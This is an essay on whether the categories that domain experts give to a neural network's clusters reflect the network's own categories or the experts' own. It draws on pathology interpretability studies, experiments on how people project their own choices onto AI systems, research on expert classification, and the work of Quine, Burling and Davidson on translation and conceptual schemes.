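# Whose categories are recovered when an expert answers questions about a model

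## What the expert is asked, and what counts as a model's category

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of several classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, but nobody writes down the resulting rule. The network may divide the pictures more finely than the labels require, or in a different way. People who want to know those divisions often show an expert in the subject, such as a pathologist or an ornithologist, groups of pictures that the network treats alike. They ask the expert what each group is and how the groups are related.

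Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*, did this with a network that detects prostate cancer. The network takes a small square, or tile, of a scanned biopsy and predicts whether the middle of the tile contains cancerous tissue. It classified every whole slide in its test set correctly. Bajger and colleagues used an algorithm to sort spots in the tissue into six groups by the similarity of the numbers that the network computes in its deepest convolutional layer, shortly before its output. The groups were numbered 1 to 6 and had no names until a pathologist looked at coloured maps of them. The pathologist described group 1 as bundles of tissue with sparse, elongated nuclei, group 4 as small round holes and their surroundings, and group 6 as the edges of the tissue. For groups 3 and 5, the pathologist wrote only that they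 resembled and overlapped with groups 1 and 2.

Other teams also arrange the groups into a hierarchy. In *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies* (2025), Liu, Polack and colleagues trained a network on colon-cancer slides without labels and obtained 47 groups of tiles. Two pathologists and a medical researcher described each group from 32 randomly chosen tiles. The team then placed the groups under eight broader headings, including muscle, fat, dead tissue and tumour epithelium.

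An expert is needed because the algorithm only numbers its groups, and laypeople often can't recognise what is in the pictures well enough to name them. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got its labels from members of the general public. When 20 specialists checked 13,450 of its photographs of wild animals for *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), they found 12 percent of the labels wrong. Of the photographs labelled "centipede", 60 percent were wrong, and most of those showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. A layperson who had to name a network's group of millipedes might well call it "centipedes". But using an expert also creates a difficulty, because the expert already has a finished classification of the subject.

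### Three readings of one question

An expert might be asked "Are all of these birds?" or a narrower question for which some measurements exist, "Are all of these waterbirds?" Suppose an ornithologist is shown twenty photographs that a classifier has labelled "waterbird". Eighteen show ducks and gulls, one shows a sparrow in front of a lake, and the last shows a blurred tern, which the ornithologist mistakes for a swallow.

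Suppose an ornithologist is shown twenty photographs that a classifier gave the same label, and is asked whether they all belong to one category. If the question is about zoology, the answer is no, because one of the birds is a sparrow. If it is about how the ornithologist sorts the photographs, the answer is also no, but the ornithologist would set two apart, one of them by mistake. If it is about the classifier, the answer is yes, because it gave all twenty the same label. An ornithologist who says "no" has answered one of the first two questions correctly and the question about the classifier wrongly, and the wording would not reveal the mix-up.

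The sparrow example is realistic. Networks that learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds often rely on the background, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains in its running example. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), 90 percent of waterbirds in the training pictures appeared over water and 90 percent of landbirds over land, and the test pictures reversed those proportions. A network with standard training got 66 percent of the test pictures right, while one trained on balanced backgrounds got 90 percent. A rule that used only the background would have scored about 10 percent. So the standard network's "waterbird" category seems to be a mixture of bird and setting that has no name in ornithology.

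The *expert's own classification* is how the expert sorts the inputs when asked about the subject matter rather than the model. Luccioni and Rolnick asked for this: "To the extent of your knowledge, does the label correspond to the animal" in the picture, with "maybe" as a permitted answer. A specialist's classification of animal photographs is usually good evidence of the zoological facts, but in other fields expert classification is weaker evidence. In *MIXTURE of human expertise and deep learning*, Uegami, Bychkov and colleagues (2022) note that pathologists agree poorly when they read the same tissue for interstitial pneumonia, a family of lung diseases. An expert's classification can therefore differ from the facts even when no model is involved.

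### Extension and description

The *extension* of a category is the set of inputs that fall in it. A *description* is the words someone gives for it. The distinction goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Räz (2023) applies it to networks in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, using "meaning" instead of "description". He points out that a set of instances does not determine the meaning. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

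Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger and so contained more white pixels. Three descriptions of the "star" category therefore fit every picture: star-shaped, many white pixels, and located on a certain diagonal. All three would also fit new pictures of the same kind. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. An observer who had seen only the original kind of picture would have called the category "stars", and every picture would have matched that label.

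The prostate network is a less artificial example. The pathologist described group 2 as chains of densely packed nuclei. In slides with a tumour, this pattern corresponds to carcinoma, but in slides without one it also includes normal epithelium, the healthy lining of the glands. A pathologist who had seen only slides with tumours could reasonably have written "carcinoma". That description would not fit the normal epithelium in healthy slides, and it would also change the group's place in a hierarchy, since only "carcinoma" belongs under "tumour".

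### Where to look for a category

A *model's category* is a set of inputs that the model treats alike in its outputs or internal activity, whether or not people have a word for it. Investigators look for this similar treatment in three places.

A model's outputs are the most accessible source of its categories. Inputs that receive the same label form a category in the simplest sense, and the model's pattern of mistakes reveals broader ones. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (Kang and Lin, 2021) builds a hierarchy of classes from a classifier's confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The method doesn't require access to the network's interior.

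Internal activations are the numbers that a network's units compute on the way to an output. *ExpertLens* (2025) looks for a hierarchy among them and reports that the units tied to narrower concepts largely overlap with the units tied to the broader concept above them. The "experts" in its title are neurons, not people. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further by changing activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many simpler components, one of which the researchers named "blue feathers". When they turned this component down for a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a grey relative, which ties the component to the output, at least for this bird.

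The philosophical essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates content from vehicle, a useful distinction when discussing activations. The content is the thing in the world that the network detects, such as fur. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries the content. An ornithologist can say something useful about content but has no special knowledge of vehicles.

Clustering also starts from activations. An algorithm groups inputs with similar activations, and the expert sees the groups, as the pathologists in the prostate and colon studies did. The investigators partly determine the number of groups, so that number doesn't show how many categories the network has. Bajger and colleagues tried four, six and eight groups, and related groups merged at the lower numbers. Liu and colleagues got 125 groups from a finer setting in a preliminary round, then arrived at 47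 through statistical tests of several settings. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* used 25, chosen by judging when the groups looked uniform.

The three places may give different answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an evolutionary search and the other by ordinary training. Their outputs match at every point, but their internal units divide up the picture very differently. The networks are tiny and each produces a single image, so the comparison shows only that such a gap is possible.

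The prostate network shows something similar, however. Its outputs separate slides with tumours from slides without them, but group 2 includes both carcinoma and normal epithelium. Bajger and colleagues could reproduce the network's answers on 10,000 tiles with 98 percent accuracy from the strengths of the six groups alone, and group 2 counted towards cancer. About 84 percent of the tiles were negative, so always answering "no" would already do fairly well. The network treats carcinoma and normal epithelium alike to some extent in that layer, under that clustering, but not in its final answers, so a claim about the model's categories has to specify where in the model they apply.

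### Projection, alien categories and anchored answers

*Projection* is answering a question about the model using one's own categories. Both subject experts and AI researchers do it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe a bias among researchers towards finding human-like concepts in networks. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the unit a new word, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Experiments are needed to find out how often subject experts project.

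An *alien category* is one that the model uses reliably and that matches no existing human concept. Hewitt and colleagues give an example from chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a concept can be alien and still learnable. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an experiment with a language model. Researchers had trained an invented word to produce single-sentence answers, and when they asked the model for synonyms, it gave "lack". People don't use "lack" this way, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions made the answers substantially shorter, which showed that the model's usage was consistent.

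An *anchored answer* commits the expert to a testable statement about the model's behaviour. "The network will answer 'cancer' for any tile dominated by group 2" is anchored, because one can run the network on such tiles and check. "Group 2 is carcinoma" is not, because it describes only the tissue. The five pathologists in the breast-cancer study described their 25 groups without knowing the network's predictions. This kept them from copying the predictions, but their free descriptions of tissue were still not claims about the network.

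Liu and colleagues came closer with an odd-one-out test. The medical researcher saw three rows of five tiles, two rows from one group and one from another, and had to pick the stray row. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. In 50 trials per group on the original slides, the researcher made no mistakes for 17 of the 47 groups and scored between 84 and 98 percent on the rest. This is good evidence that a trained observer can tell the groups apart. It doesn't show that the descriptions attached to the groups are correct, since someone can spot a stray row without being able to describe the other two correctly.

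### Two errors

An analysis can go wrong by reporting the expert's categories as the model's. Uegami and colleagues show how easily one set can replace the other, although they made the replacement openly and for a different purpose. They clustered lung tissue with a network that had learned without labels, and settled on 80 clusters at the highest magnification. Two pathologists merged the clusters they considered synonymous, put those they could not explain into a class called "other", and left out those that mixed several findings. Eight classes remained. One of them, fibroblastic foci, had never formed a pure cluster, however many clusters the team allowed, so the team clustered a further set of slides rich in such foci and added the result. The aim was to train a new classifier, and the merged classes helped it predict a diagnosis better than the raw clusters did. But the eight classes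 would be a badly misleading description of the first network's categories, because the editing removed the places where the network and the pathologists differed and added a category that the network's clusters had lacked.

The eight headings in the colon study are a milder case. Liu and colleagues based them partly on how similar the network's activations were and partly on the tissue composition their own experts had recorded. Group 12, which contains both ordinary tumour epithelium and mucinous tumour, sits between two headings. A reader of the finished hierarchy cannot tell which of its boundaries came from the network.

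The opposite error is to mistake noise for a category that the model has and people lack. Räz separates two cases in which a network's internal state corresponds to no human concept: the network may have failed to represent anything, or it may represent something that people cannot grasp. To an expert looking at a group of pictures, both can appear as a group without a name. Clustering can also split one category into several if the number of clusters is set high. When Uegami and colleagues asked for many clusters, they found the same tissue findings scattered over several of them. Anyone who took each cluster for a category would wrongly conclude that the network draws distinctions no pathologist can see. Groups 1 and 3 of the prostate network raise the same concern.

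Leaving out the puzzling groups does not help either. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists assigned tissue classes to regions of a map of a pathology network's activations, and could mark a region "???" when unsure. The investigators excluded those marks when they calculated the pathologists' agreement. This is reasonable for comparing the class names they chose, but an alien category, or plain noise, would be easiest to notice in the regions marked "???".

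## How much experts answer from their own categories

Researchers usually measure projection by asking people to predict what an AI system will do, then comparing the predictions with what the system does and with what people would do themselves. Most of these experiments used laypeople. The evidence about specialists is less direct, and much of it comes from studies of how specialists classify things when no model is involved.

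### Predicting an image classifier's mistakes

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, start from the idea that people think about an AI system much as they think about another person. Psychologists have evidence that people who know little about a stranger's beliefs first assume those beliefs resemble their own. They draw three hypotheses from this. The first is that people who have seen no explanation of an AI system's decisions will expect it to decide as they would. The second is that an explanation will help them more where that expectation is wrong than where it is right. The third is that they will interpret the explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given themselves.

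The researchers measured *fidelity*, the share of inputs for which a person correctly predicts the model's output. They showed participants 89 photographs, each with a correct label and a wrong one, and asked which label a standard image classifier had chosen. The classifier had got 30 photographs right and 59 wrong, and for those 59 the wrong label shown was the one it had chosen. Anyone who simply named the object would therefore predict the classifier correctly 30 times and incorrectly 59 times. One group of 41 participants saw only the photographs and labels. Another group of 46 also saw a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier.

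Without the maps, participants chose the correct label in 73 percent of trials. Even if they chose it every time for the 30 photographs that the classifier got right, they must also have chosen it in about 59 percent of trials with the ones the classifier got wrong. So they predicted at most about 41 percent of the classifier's mistakes, which is less than the half that tossing a coin would have predicted.

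The maps raised fidelity by 14 percentage points on the photographs the classifier got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points on those the classifier got right. For one photograph, participants without a map leaned towards "toaster", while those with a map strongly favoured "quill", the classifier's answer. But for 33 of the 89 photographs, fidelity was lower with the map than without it.

To test how people interpret the maps, Yang and colleagues asked other participants to outline the regions of each photograph that mattered for a given label. They then used Bayes' rule to predict how someone who saw photograph x and map e would judge the probability that the classifier had chosen label c:

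P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) · P(c | x)

The term P(c | x) is the share of participants who expected label c without a map. The term p(e | c, x) rises exponentially with the similarity between the map and the regions people had outlined for that label, and the formula's one adjustable number sets how steeply it rises. Across the photographs, the fidelity the formula predicted had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured fidelity. The formula also predicted participants' answers better than a version that ignored the maps.

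If this account is right, projection affects both an expert's first guess and how the expert reads evidence about the model. A pathologist who sees a heat map centred on densely packed nuclei may take it to confirm that the network has found carcinoma, because a pathologist would look for carcinoma there. However, the network may respond to dense nuclei of any kind.

A belief that image classifiers are usually right could also explain the 73 percent. Someone who merely believed this would have given much the same answers as someone who projected, and Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they themselves saw in each photograph. To separate the two explanations, a study would need tasks without a correct answer and a record of what each person would choose.

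### Expecting an AI system to share one's tastes

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) used such tasks in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and gave them nine decisions about small sums of money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or how many to bet on a gamble. Subjects then predicted the average choice of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and had instructions to decide on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the true average.

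Subjects' own tastes affected their predictions in all nine problems, even though every subject was predicting the same nine averages. On one of the gambles, someone who bet 10 tokens more than average expected the chatbot to bet about 3.7 tokens more than the average subject expected, a slope of about 0.37. Across the problems, the slope ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Subjects might have remembered their own choices and repeated them as predictions. He and colleagues therefore asked for a prediction about a problem that no subject had faced, giving from an endowment of 200 tokens. Subjects who had been generous in the other giving problems expected more generosity in this one. Subjects' choices in each of those problems explained between 11 and 18 percent of the variation in predictions, while their choices in each gamble explained less than 4 percent. Subjects seem to have projected a trait,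 generosity, rather than just repeating a remembered number.

He and colleagues distinguish this *self-projection* from *anthropomorphic projection*, the tendency to expect an AI system to behave like people in general. On average, subjects gave away 27 of their 100 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction lay between the average human choice and the chatbot's choice, but only 8 to 20 percent of the way to the chatbot's. In the ninth, a gamble, the average prediction was further from the chatbot's choice than the average human choice was. People bet 32 tokens, the chatbot bet 12, and the average prediction was 36.

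In a supplementary experiment, 300 new subjects faced the same choices and predicted what other people would choose. He and colleagues divided the slope for the chatbot by the slope for people in each problem. The ratio ranged from 0.63 to 1.24, with an average of 0.87, so subjects projected onto the chatbot nearly as much as onto strangers. More frequent users of generative AI did not project noticeably less, and their predictions weren't more accurate.

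These were economic choices, not classifications, and newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is the more durable finding, because it appears as disagreement between people about the same fact, whatever that fact is. That seems right, since how far people misjudge a model on average has to be measured again for each model.

### From one answer to the next

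An expert who describes a category also has to extend it, using how the model treats some inputs to predict how it will treat others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of prediction with language models. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

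For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not revise their estimates, but the revisions they did make were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses and tested it on new pairs of questions. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, it correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would likely change what people expect on a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic.

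The models' successes did not follow the same pattern. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in one puzzle about a football team, but failed on another with almost the same wording. Respondents who saw it solve the first puzzle became more confident that it would solve the second. An ornithologist who has seen a bird classifier recognise mallards could make the same mistake by expecting it to recognise teal, since both are ducks. But a classifier that relies on water in the background may fail on a teal standing in a field.

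Vafa and colleagues also compared how well people judge language models and other people, using chemistry questions and logic puzzles. When respondents became more confident that a person would answer correctly, that person's accuracy rose. The relationship was less clear for language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, but the comparison suggests that people's sense of which questions belong together suits human minds better than it suits models.

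Their main experiment also ranked eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when errors in both directions counted equally, but worst for a user who would rely on a model only when at least 99 percent confident. The second ranking deserves little weight because the eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with their small language model.

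*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a similar warning to researchers who substitute language models for human subjects. A model may define "metaphor" correctly and then fail to recognise metaphors in a text, which a person who knew the definition would find easy. The paper makes an argument about how people generalise but offers no new measurement of their expectations. All eight models studied by Vafa and colleagues are now several generations old, so we can't assume that their results apply to current models.

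### From lay subjects to specialists

None of these three research teams recruited specialists. He et al. and Vafa et al. used ordinary members of Prolific, and Yang et al. showed their participants photographs of common objects and animals. The participants who looked at photographs were like experts in one respect, because they found the pictures easy to classify and had little reason to doubt their answers.

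The three experiments don't show whether specialists project more or less than laypeople. Specialists have a more detailed and more settled classification of their own, which gives them more to project. But they also know which features normally identify an object, so they may notice sooner when a model doesn't use those features.

*Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about artificial general intelligence, argues that people, including AI experts, tend to interpret an opaque technology through their own experience because it is the most readily available template. The paper bases this argument on general research about anthropomorphism, not on a test of AI experts. Professionals in other fields do misjudge language models. He et al. cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 could harm management consultants' work, because the model did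 badly at some tasks that seemed similar to ones it did well.

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) describes a case closer to questioning an expert. Its eight participants could reliably identify a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. They could also predict an AI system's classifications better than their own diagnoses alone would explain, so people with diagnostic skill can answer a question about a model without merely reporting their own diagnosis. But when the participants had to decide whether to certify the AI system's diagnosis, their decisions depended mostly on whether they agreed with it.

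Relying on your own diagnosis is a sensible way to judge whether someone else's is correct. Still, the result suggests that the same people will answer about the model when asked to predict it, and about the patient when asked to approve its output. The evidence is weak, because there were only eight participants and data on agreement came from only six of them.

### Specialists with different classifications

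The categories an expert projects depend on the expert's occupation. In 1997, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers in the Chicago area to sort the same trees into groups of their own choosing. All three kinds of specialist knew trees well but sorted them differently. Taxonomists and maintenance workers gave different weight to the trees' physical features, and landscapers grouped trees by their uses. If a network put lindens and plane trees in one group, a landscaper might recognise the group as "street trees", while a taxonomist might consider it a mistake.

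Expertise doesn't always bring people closer to scientific classification. Boster and Johnson reported in 1989 that commercial fishermen's groupings of ocean fish matched scientific taxonomy less closely than novices' groupings did, possibly because the fishermen sorted fish by what mattered for their work.

People can also agree on what belongs in a category and still disagree about its best examples. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each one was. The two groups' ratings followed different patterns, and neither group's best examples were the average trees. An expert who calls a model's group "not really typical trees" may be reporting a standard that comes from working with trees.

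Even specialists who have learned the same classification may apply it differently. *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (Stevens, Lord and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the Basic Formal Ontology, a hierarchy of very general classes such as "object", "process" and "role". Biomedical researchers place their own narrower classes under these so that different databases are compatible. In the study, eight experts in the ontology placed 46 familiar things from travel under its classes. This task resembles asking an expert where one of a model's categories belongs in a hierarchy.

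Across all 46 items, the eight experts chose the same category as the experimenters 51 percent of the time. All eight agreed with the experimenters on ten items, including "tourist", which they classified as a role. On nine others, none did. For example, the experimenters had classified "flood plain" as a spatiotemporal interval, while the experts' most common answer was "site", the ontology's class for places.

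Part of this disagreement may have had other causes. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the later answers, and Stevens and colleagues accept that some of their descriptions may have been vague and some of their verdicts wrong. Still, the participants were using a written classification with definitions, and most gave themselves the highest possible rating for expertise in it. An expert who places a model's unnamed groups in a hierarchy has less guidance.

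### What agreement between experts is worth

Investigators often respond to such differences by asking several experts and trusting the answers they agree on. Stevens and colleagues found that, on average, 69 percent of the experts chose the most popular answer, while 51 percent chose the experimenters' answer. One explanation they offer is that the experts "form a cluster" and agree more with each other than with outsiders. The two percentages are weak support for this, since the most popular answer can never have fewer votes than the experimenters' answer. The nine items on which nobody chose the experimenters' answer are more suggestive. But even if the experts agreed on one of those items, an investigator could not tell from their agreement alone whether they were right or had merely learned the same habit.

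Shared training is a more serious problem when the question is about a model. Suppose five pathologists look at tiles that a network treats alike, and all five call them carcinoma. They learned to recognise carcinoma from similar textbooks and slides, so if the tiles look like carcinoma to someone with that training, all five would probably give that answer whether the network responds to carcinoma or to any densely packed nuclei.

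Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If the pathologists would agree with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and their agreement does not change the odds. Adding five more pathologists with the same training would not help. An investigator can find out how much of the experts' agreement comes from training by having them answer before they see any of the model's behaviour.

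He and colleagues' model of projection shows what a larger panel can and can't correct. In their model, a person's prediction of the AI system's choice is

ρ · (own choice) + (1 − ρ) · (average human choice) + r · b

where b is the difference between the AI system's choice and the average human choice. The number ρ measures self-projection, and r measures how much of the difference people anticipate. Averaged over many people, their own choices become the average human choice, ρ drops out, and the panel's prediction is the average human choice plus r · b. The panel has cancelled out personal quirks, but any error that its members share remains. In the eight problems where the average prediction moved in the right direction, it still missed at least 80 percent of the difference. A panel of pathologists would likewise cancel out one member's odd habits while keeping the categories that they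 all learned in training.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence about a network when they have less training in common. If a landscaper and a taxonomist independently expect a network to separate the same two groups of trees, the habits of one profession can't fully explain their agreement, though habits common to most people still could. Disagreement can be more informative, because the network treats an input the same way whoever is looking at it. If two experts give incompatible answers to the same question about the network, at least one is wrong.

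### Where projection gives the right answer

Projection often produces correct answers, because most classifiers learn from labels that people supplied. If an expert always classifies correctly and assumes that the model does too, the expert's fidelity equals the model's accuracy. A pathologist who diagnosed every test slide correctly could have predicted all the prostate-cancer network's slide-level answers without knowing anything about the network, because it also diagnosed every slide correctly. An equally reliable ornithologist would have predicted only about two thirds of the waterbird network's answers on pictures with reversed backgrounds, but probably far more on pictures like those in its training set.

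Yang and colleagues made projection seem less accurate than it would be in ordinary use, because the classifier had got two thirds of their photographs wrong. That was reasonable for studying how people predict mistakes. But a good classifier gets far fewer everyday photographs wrong, so people who project would predict its answers correctly most of the time.

The supplementary experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the accuracy of predictions depends on the target. Subjects who predicted other people's gifts from 100 tokens guessed 24 on average, when the true figure was 20. Those who predicted the chatbot's gifts had missed by 17. The two groups projected to a broadly similar degree, but projection gave the first group accurate predictions because the people they were predicting resembled them.

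An expert who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably start by assuming that it sorts inputs as the expert would. A correct prediction based on this assumption is poor evidence that the expert understands the model's category, because the expert would have made the same prediction without seeing the model. An expert who predicts a model's final answers correctly may also still misjudge the groups inside it, as the prostate network's mixed group 2 shows. The assumption is most reliable for an accurate model's outputs on ordinary inputs, where investigators least need an expert. They usually bring one in to name internal groups or explain strange mistakes, where there is much less reason to expect the expert and the model to sort alike.

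## Deciding beforehand what would make an answer correct

A pathologist looking at group 2 of the prostate network might call it "carcinoma", "densely packed nuclei" or "chains of dark dots". Testing more tissue can help choose between such descriptions, as when the healthy slides ruled out "carcinoma". But some philosophers have argued that some of these choices would stay open even if an investigator knew everything the subject would ever do. If they are right, testing can settle those choices only after the investigator has decided what "correct" means.

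### Translating an unknown language

Quine (1960), in the chapter *Translation and Meaning* of *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. The linguist can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist has to question speakers, as well as listen to them, to test the guess. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one sentence at a time, so the linguist's notes would show three sets of occasions that never overlap. The linguist would have to ask speakers to find out that they would accept "Animal" on every occasion when they said "Rabbit". Many image classifiers create the same difficulty because they give each picture a single label. A classifier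 that labels a photograph "mallard" doesn't also label it "duck" or "bird", so the pictures under its labels never overlap, even though it may have learned that some categories contain others.

Quine points out that when a linguist asks speakers questions, the linguist's suggestions may slant the answers. The linguist also has to guess which responses mean yes and no, for instance by repeating the speakers' own remarks to them and seeing which response usually follows.

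The linguist can then ask "Gavagai?" in many situations, but must check whether the rabbit prompts the answer. If a sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, speakers may agree to it all day, including when a rabbit runs past. So the linguist asks before and after presenting a rabbit. If the answer changes from no to yes, the rabbit's appearance prompted the yes. Quine defines the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as everything that would prompt the speaker to agree to it, paired with everything that would prompt the speaker to disagree. These prompts are patterns of stimulation, such as light reaching the eye, rather than rabbits, because a good enough fake would prompt the same answer.

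Quine argues that even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, "gavagai" could refer to rabbits, their parts, or brief stages of a rabbit's life, since all of these are in view whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first have to translate the words for "same" and "one", and could translate them in a way that preserves any of these readings. Quine concludes that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible with each other. He calls this the *indeterminacy of translation*. He adds that the more directly a sentence depends on what is happening at the moment, the less its translations can differ.

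In the stars and moons experiment, moving the shapes showed which description was right. Quine makes the stronger claim that some alternatives would pass every such test.

The claim matters little to an investigator who only wants to know which pictures belong to a category. An ordinary picture that contains a rabbit also contains rabbit parts, so "rabbit" and "rabbit part" pick out the same pictures. If a hierarchy link is a claim about sets of pictures, the category belongs under both "animal" and "body part", because every picture in it shows an animal and also shows body parts. The two descriptions conflict only if the investigator wants the one that captures what the network "means".

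Investigators also have better evidence than Quine's linguist. They can run a classifier on as many pictures as they like, and hints from the person asking don't affect its output. They can also look inside it. Quine thought looking inside a speaker's head would be inappropriate even if feasible, because he was interested in the usage that speakers share and not in one person's wiring. Investigators studying a network often do want to know about its wiring.

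### God's truth or hocus-pocus

Anthropologists faced a practical version of the problem when they studied words for relatives. In *componential analysis*, the analyst looks for a few distinctions, or components, that separate each term in a set from all the others. Sex and generation are enough to separate "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter". *Componential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, traces the first use of the method in ethnography to Goodenough's 1951 work on kinship in Truk, in Micronesia. By 1960 Wallace and Atkins were asking how far such analyses reflected the way the speakers themselves classified their relatives.

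Burling (1964), in *Cognition and Componential Analysis*, objected that analysts had noticed alternative solutions without considering how many were logically possible. For example, an analyst can divide the English terms "father," "mother," "son" and "daughter" into two pairs in three ways: males and females, parents and children, or father and daughter against mother and son. Any two of these divisions separate all four terms. So there are three analyses with two components each, and all three fit every correct use of the words, including the two that use the third division, which looks strange to an English speaker.

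The number of possible hierarchies grows quickly as terms are added. If every group splits in two, four terms can be arranged in 15 hierarchies, and the eight broad headings in the colon-cancer study can be arranged in 135,135. Most of these would put very different tissues together, but an analyst who is free to decide which similarities count could defend many of them.

Burling's subtitle was "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?" A "God's truth" analysis describes something that really exists in the language, while a "hocus-pocus" analysis is a set of rules that happens to work. Burling leaned well towards hocus-pocus, according to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964*, a collection of article summaries. He thought anthropologists should be content to show how people apply words to things and stop looking for the cognitive structure behind the words. One analysis he criticised was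 Charles Frake's classification of disease terms in Subanun, a language of Mindanao in the Philippines. Frake had not analysed the whole set of terms, and Burling asked why he had chosen his analysis when there might be hundreds of others.

Frake and Dell Hymes both published comments, and Burling replied that complete analyses of whole vocabularies would persuade him, not arguments about method. He suggested American names for trees as a test. *Hocus Pocus and Extensionism in Central Malaya* (1970) offers a more hopeful answer, based on the kinship terms of the Semai in Malaya. It compares definitions of the terms with one another and with the Semai's own rules for using them properly. The inconsistencies seem to suggest that a modified componential analysis does match the speakers' categories, provided that terms can have both primary and derived meanings.

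The Semai study answered Burling in the right way, by using evidence beyond which words people apply to which relatives. His argument is strong against anyone who infers a speaker's categories from naming alone, but further evidence can eliminate some of the alternatives. An image classifier can't state rules of proper usage, but its mistakes can provide such evidence. If a classifier of family photographs often mistook sons for fathers and hardly ever mistook daughters for fathers, that would be some evidence that it treats fathers and sons as more alike than fathers and daughters, though it wouldn't prove that only one analysis was left.

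### Could a network's categories be wholly alien?

Quine and Burling worried that too many interpretations fit the evidence. The opposite worry is that a network might divide up the world so differently from us that no interpretation fits. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody could recognise a wholly alien way of thinking as a way of thinking.

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into each other. Two schemes would then differ only where translation fails. If nobody could translate something into our language at all, we would need some other reason to call it a language, and the usual suggestion is that its sentences fit the speakers' experience. Davidson argues that fitting all possible experience amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but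 not translatable". But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, he argues, we have no independent grasp of what it means to call the sentences true.

Davidson treats partial failures separately, using an everyday example. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. But you can only reason this way if you assume that your friend is right about most other things. You need to know what people believe to know what they mean, and vice versa. Davidson concludes that an interpreter has to begin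 by assuming general agreement, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*.

If the argument is sound, it rules out a complete set of concepts that shares nothing with ours but that we could still identify as a set of concepts. It doesn't rule out local differences. Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple word whose extension no word in another language matches, as long as both languages refer to the same objects. An alien category is such a difference, since the network and the expert receive the same pictures.

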